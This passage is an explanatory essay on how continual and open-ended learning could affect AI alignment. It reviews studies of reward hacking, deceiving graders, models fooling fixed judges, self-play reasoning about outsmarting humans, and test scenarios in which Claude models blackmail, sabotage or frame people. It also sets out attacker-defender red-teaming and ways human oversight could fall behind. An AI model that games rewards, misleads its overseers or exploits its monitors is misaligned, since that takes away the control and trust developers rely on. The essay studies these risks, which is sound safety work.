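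*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) instead limits how far alignment may drift at any point in training, not only at the end. This matters for a deployed learner because people use it while it is still changing. Researchers measure the drift by testing how safe the model remains when they change its weights slightly in several directions. Doing this constantly would take too much compute, so the paper looks for the individual training examples that speed up the drift.

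#### Possible benefits

Continual learning could also help with alignment. If an agent's memories were readable, monitors could check them as well as its actions and written reasoning. An honest agent that remembered what it had done could explain its decisions better. Developers could also correct a failure soon after it appeared, although according to the post, a method that works well for learning new skills might not work as well for alignment.

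There is some evidence that AI can help with such corrections. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods significantly reduced the problems, including on a benchmark the agents had not used, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They did better than those of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours. But public benchmarks already existed for these problems, and a continual learner's values could change in ways that no benchmark measures.

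### If only other learners supply novelty

If the strict reading of the claim is right, a system can keep growing only by training among other agents with their own rewards, and it will keep earning reward for handling them well. It may do this by bargaining, hiding its intentions, exploiting a weaker player or cooperating. Training would strengthen whichever of these worked best in the current population.

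Experiments support this step for both exploitation and cooperation. Hide-and-seek agents used a quirk of their simulator against their rivals, and Rosseau and colleagues' agents learned to cooperate when they shared enough artificial genes. We are inferring that a system would carry these habits into its dealings with people. Skills from hide-and-seek carried over poorly to other tasks, so bad habits might not carry over either. But the language models in *SPIRAL* got better at mathematics by playing games, and a model practises negotiation in the same language it uses with people.

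Testing would also be harder. An agent may be honest only because of how its current partners respond. For example, if its trading partners check every price, it has no reason to overcharge, but it might start when it meets partners who don't check. Developers would need to test the agent with many kinds of partner, including some that it could easily exploit.

If the strict reading is right, developers could limit a system by keeping it away from other learners, because it would eventually stop improving. But the limit might be so high that the system becomes dangerous before reaching it. AlphaGo Zero passed the best human players by playing only against itself, which doesn't count as learning from others on this reading.

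Isolation would also be hard to maintain, because people are learners too. Users who adapt to a system change the tasks it faces, so a completely isolated system could not learn from its users.

### If a world without agents is enough

If mathematics or experiments on the physical world can supply novelty indefinitely, isolating a system from other learners does not limit how far it can improve. A system with a proof checker and enough computing power could keep improving without meeting another learner, and a rule that restricted only multi-agent training would not apply to it. This remains an inference, because experiments such as Minimo's covered only a few rounds.

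There is much better evidence that a system can learn bad habits without rivals. In Bailey and colleagues' theorem-proving experiment, an error in the reward was enough for the proposer to learn to write long "or" statements that only looked difficult.

Such habits are less certain to develop into deceiving people. A system that works alone on theorems has no opponent to mislead, but its environment still includes the people who grade or supervise its work. If it receives more reward when a grader believes a task is finished, it can increase its reward by misleading the grader.

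When a system writes its own tasks, developers also have less control over what it trains on. The Effective Altruism Forum user alapmi raised this problem in a post about Absolute Zero. Training from human feedback usually assumes a fixed environment in which people can adjust the rewards, but in Absolute Zero the task generator is part of the agent. In the post, alapmi asks whether existing alignment methods would still work or whether the task generator needs constraints of its own.

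The post also mentions a passage of reasoning from an eight-billion-parameter version of Absolute Zero about outsmarting "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". A single passage is weak evidence of a lasting goal, especially from a model that learned from human text before it began self-play. But it shows that a model can produce ideas about competing with people even when its training tasks contain no people.

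### If learning needs both a partner and outside material

The experiments with language models that write their own problems fit better with another possibility, in which a partner that adapts to the learner picks useful tasks and outside material supplies what is new. If so, whoever controls the task filter and the outside material would have considerable power over what the system learns. A developer could withhold documents about weapons, reject tasks that reward deception, or slow the supply of new tasks until safety tests caught up.

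The experiments provide good evidence that these controls affect learning. Removing the filter made training collapse, and removing the documents made the tasks much less varied. But withholding outside material may only slow a system down, because *SPICE* still improved its model without documents, at least over a short run.

The experiments measured skills, so we can only infer whether the same controls could steer values. A filter can reject only what it can detect. In Pu and colleagues' training loop, accuracy collapsed when the filter let through too many faulty programs, and a collapse like that is easy to notice. But if a filter let through a few tasks that rewarded dishonesty, the system's skills might keep improving, and developers might not notice the effect on its honesty.

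The safety of these controls also depends on who holds them. Someone who wanted a system to learn to attack computers could choose its documents and tasks accordingly. A system with internet access and permission to write its own filter would control both parts itself.

Researchers may soon be able to measure some of these pressures. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for calculating how much different training pressures contribute to a trait becoming more common during reinforcement learning. Researchers could train separate copies of one model, one with rivals, one with a proof checker and one with a proposer that reads documents, then use the framework to compare what makes deception more common in each.

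### Whether trained values would survive

In each of these cases, continued training might gradually replace the values that developers taught a system at the start. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks it would, if the learning were open-ended enough. He means learning like what people have done since 30,000 BC, inventing new fields and then further fields that build on them, without outside help. He doubts that language models can do this. If they can, he thinks they will need to keep updating their weights, because notes in a context window (the text a model can read at one time) could not replace centuries of new knowledge. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this the best statement of the case that the hardest tasks may require unbounded updates.

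Byrnes has also argued that such a system would need some kind of ground truth to keep its learning from going off course. He thinks this ground truth would amount to an objective, and that as the updates accumulated, the model would lose the decent behaviour it had absorbed from human text and pursue that objective ruthlessly.

Someone in the same online discussion replied that developers could keep adding character training, which teaches a model to behave like a character they have described. To see how this might help, suppose a model's original training counts as one unit and each year of further learning adds another. After 19 years, the original training makes up only 5% of the total, and its share keeps shrinking. But if character training makes up 5% of each year's material, its share of the new material stays at 5% however long the learning continues. The same person added that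 people often interpret new experiences through the values they already have, which can strengthen those values, and that an AI system might do the same.

Byrnes answered that character training depends on the human text the model first learned from. In that text, people who say they will be honest usually go on to be honest, so training a model to describe itself as honest also tends to make it behave honestly. If everyone who made that promise had then lied, the same training would produce a model that lies. The further a model moves from that text, the less reason there is to expect character training to work.

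Developers could use a separate, frozen model to judge the system's behaviour instead. Byrnes expects a system that optimises strongly against a fixed judge to find ways to fool it. If the optimisation is weak, he thinks the system will eventually drift too far for the judge's corrections to bring it back.

His point about fixed judges fits the self-play experiments, in which learners found and exploited weaknesses in opponents that never changed. His claim that ground truth must act as an objective is less secure, because Pu and colleagues' experiments showed that ground truth can enter through a filter instead of the reward. But the solver still had an objective, so his concern remains.

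Researchers also disagree about which direction of drift is dangerous. Byrnes worries about a model moving too far from its pretrained state, while *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* warns that further training tends to pull a model back towards that state, which is itself unsafe. Both could be right at different stages. A short period of extra training might undo a model's safety training, while a much longer one might erode what it learned from human text.

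### What alignment training carries over to

Whether character training can hold a system's values steady depends partly on how well the training generalises to new situations. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. They put Claude models in fictional scenarios with a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, which was to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after different kinds of extra training. Text length is in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

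| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples, with more reasoning about ethics | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasoning | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

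In the advice data, the user faced the dilemma and the model only advised them, so the data looked much less like the test than the other data did. Yet it worked as well as about 28 times as much data modelled on the test. It also gave the best overall result on a broader automated check of the model's behaviour.

The quality of the explanations mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped having Claude rewrite its advice to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the misbehaviour rate was 19%. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than only demonstrating it.

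In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories of AI systems behaving well, which reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. They also found that the benefits of the constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, which is encouraging for the reply to Byrnes. But they chose reinforcement learning environments aimed at harmlessness, which were the most likely to reduce misbehaviour anyway, while Byrnes is worried about long training on objectives unrelated to good character. The researchers also do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

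OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results. Midtraining comes between a model's initial training on text and its later training as an assistant. Training on misaligned documents at this stage made a model behave worse in situations similar to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. On more realistic tests, whether the documents were aligned or misaligned made little difference. Later training can therefore erase bad influences, and it might erase good ones just as easily.

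The two sets of results are hard to compare, because the companies used different models, documents and later training. Lindsey (2026) gives a broader and more cautious assessment in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, seven months after the company's study of ethical advice. Lindsey reports that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Claude Mythos 5.2 is also reported to be much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If that trend continues, readable notes could leave out much of what determines an agent's behaviour.

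None of this evidence covers the years of learning that Byrnes and his critics are arguing about. A direct test would alternate between long periods of training on tasks that sometimes reward cheating and short periods of character training. If misbehaviour kept rising, and each round of character training reduced it by less than the one before, that would support Byrnes's argument. If misbehaviour settled at a low level over many rounds, that would support the reply to it.

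### Staying learnable to people

Hughes and colleagues propose another safeguard, following from the learnability condition in their definition of open-endedness. If a system's products become too complex for people to learn from, the system stops being open-ended for them, and they can no longer oversee it in an informed way. Hughes and colleagues therefore think human observers matter most for safety, and a system worth building should help people keep up with it.

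In principle, a result can be both novel and learnable, since someone who could not have foreseen it may still understand it after studying the steps that led to it. The difficulty is that people have to keep up with those steps. Suppose a system produces 100 results a week, each building on earlier ones, and a team of experts has time to understand 20 of them. After a year, the team has understood 1,040 of 5,200 results. The record keeps growing, but it no longer helps the team predict what comes next. A system with a larger memory might still be able to learn from its own results, so it could remain open-ended for itself long after people had lost track.

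Developers could slow the system to a pace that people can follow, but then it would produce less novelty. Alternatively, they could build tools that explain its results, though Hughes and colleagues point out that such tools would have to explain anything the system might ever invent. Hughes and colleagues also suggest designing systems whose goal is to teach people.

A system rewarded for seeming understandable might learn to give persuasive explanations instead of accurate ones. Developers could check for this by asking people to read an explanation and then predict what the system will do in a situation they haven't seen. If the explanation doesn't improve their predictions, they haven't learned much about the system from it.

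Learnability is also not enough for safety. People might learn to predict a system's harmful actions perfectly and still be unable to prevent them. Hughes and colleagues treat guidance as a separate problem. An open-ended system often has no clear objective for its developers to change, and it is meant to be unpredictable. It would also need to alert people to unexpected and important results. They say nobody yet knows how to direct such a system towards a goal while keeping it open-ended.

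Some results are useful even if nobody understands them. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem is true even when the proof is too long for anyone to follow. We have no comparable checker for whether a system will treat people well, so human understanding matters more for alignment.

### Training attackers and defenders together

Co-evolution could also be a tool for alignment. A fixed set of safety tests gives no training signal once a model passes all of them, for the same reason that a mastered mathematics problem gives none. Developers can instead train one model to attack and another to defend:

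1. The attacker writes a request meant to make the defender do something harmful.
2. The defender responds.
3. A judge decides whether the response was harmful.
4. The attacker earns reward if it was, and the defender earns reward if it wasn't.
5. The training program updates both models.

The defender also needs reward for helping with harmless requests, since otherwise it could win by refusing everything.

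Earlier experiments with games and simulated evolution suggest how training a defender against an attacker could go wrong. The defender might forget how to resist old attacks, so the training program should keep past attackers. One side might get so far ahead that neither receives a useful training signal. The attacker might also settle on a few types of attack and miss other weaknesses, so developers can't assume that the defender is safe when attacks stop working. They could check by training a new attacker from scratch or by asking people to look for attacks.

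The format of the attacks also limits which failures this training can find. An attacker that writes single requests won't reveal a failure that develops as the defender accumulates memories over months. To find such failures, the attacker would have to control what the defender experiences over a long period, which would make each round much slower.

A reader of *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggested that an agent and its overseer could also learn together, so that the agent could not keep exploiting the same biases in a fixed judge. This would address part of Byrnes's objection, but developers would also have to keep the overseer aligned. Two models that check only each other can go wrong together, much as R-Zero's answer labels became less accurate without an outside check. People could check a random sample of the overseer's decisions to keep it accurate,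 as long as they still understand the cases it is judging.
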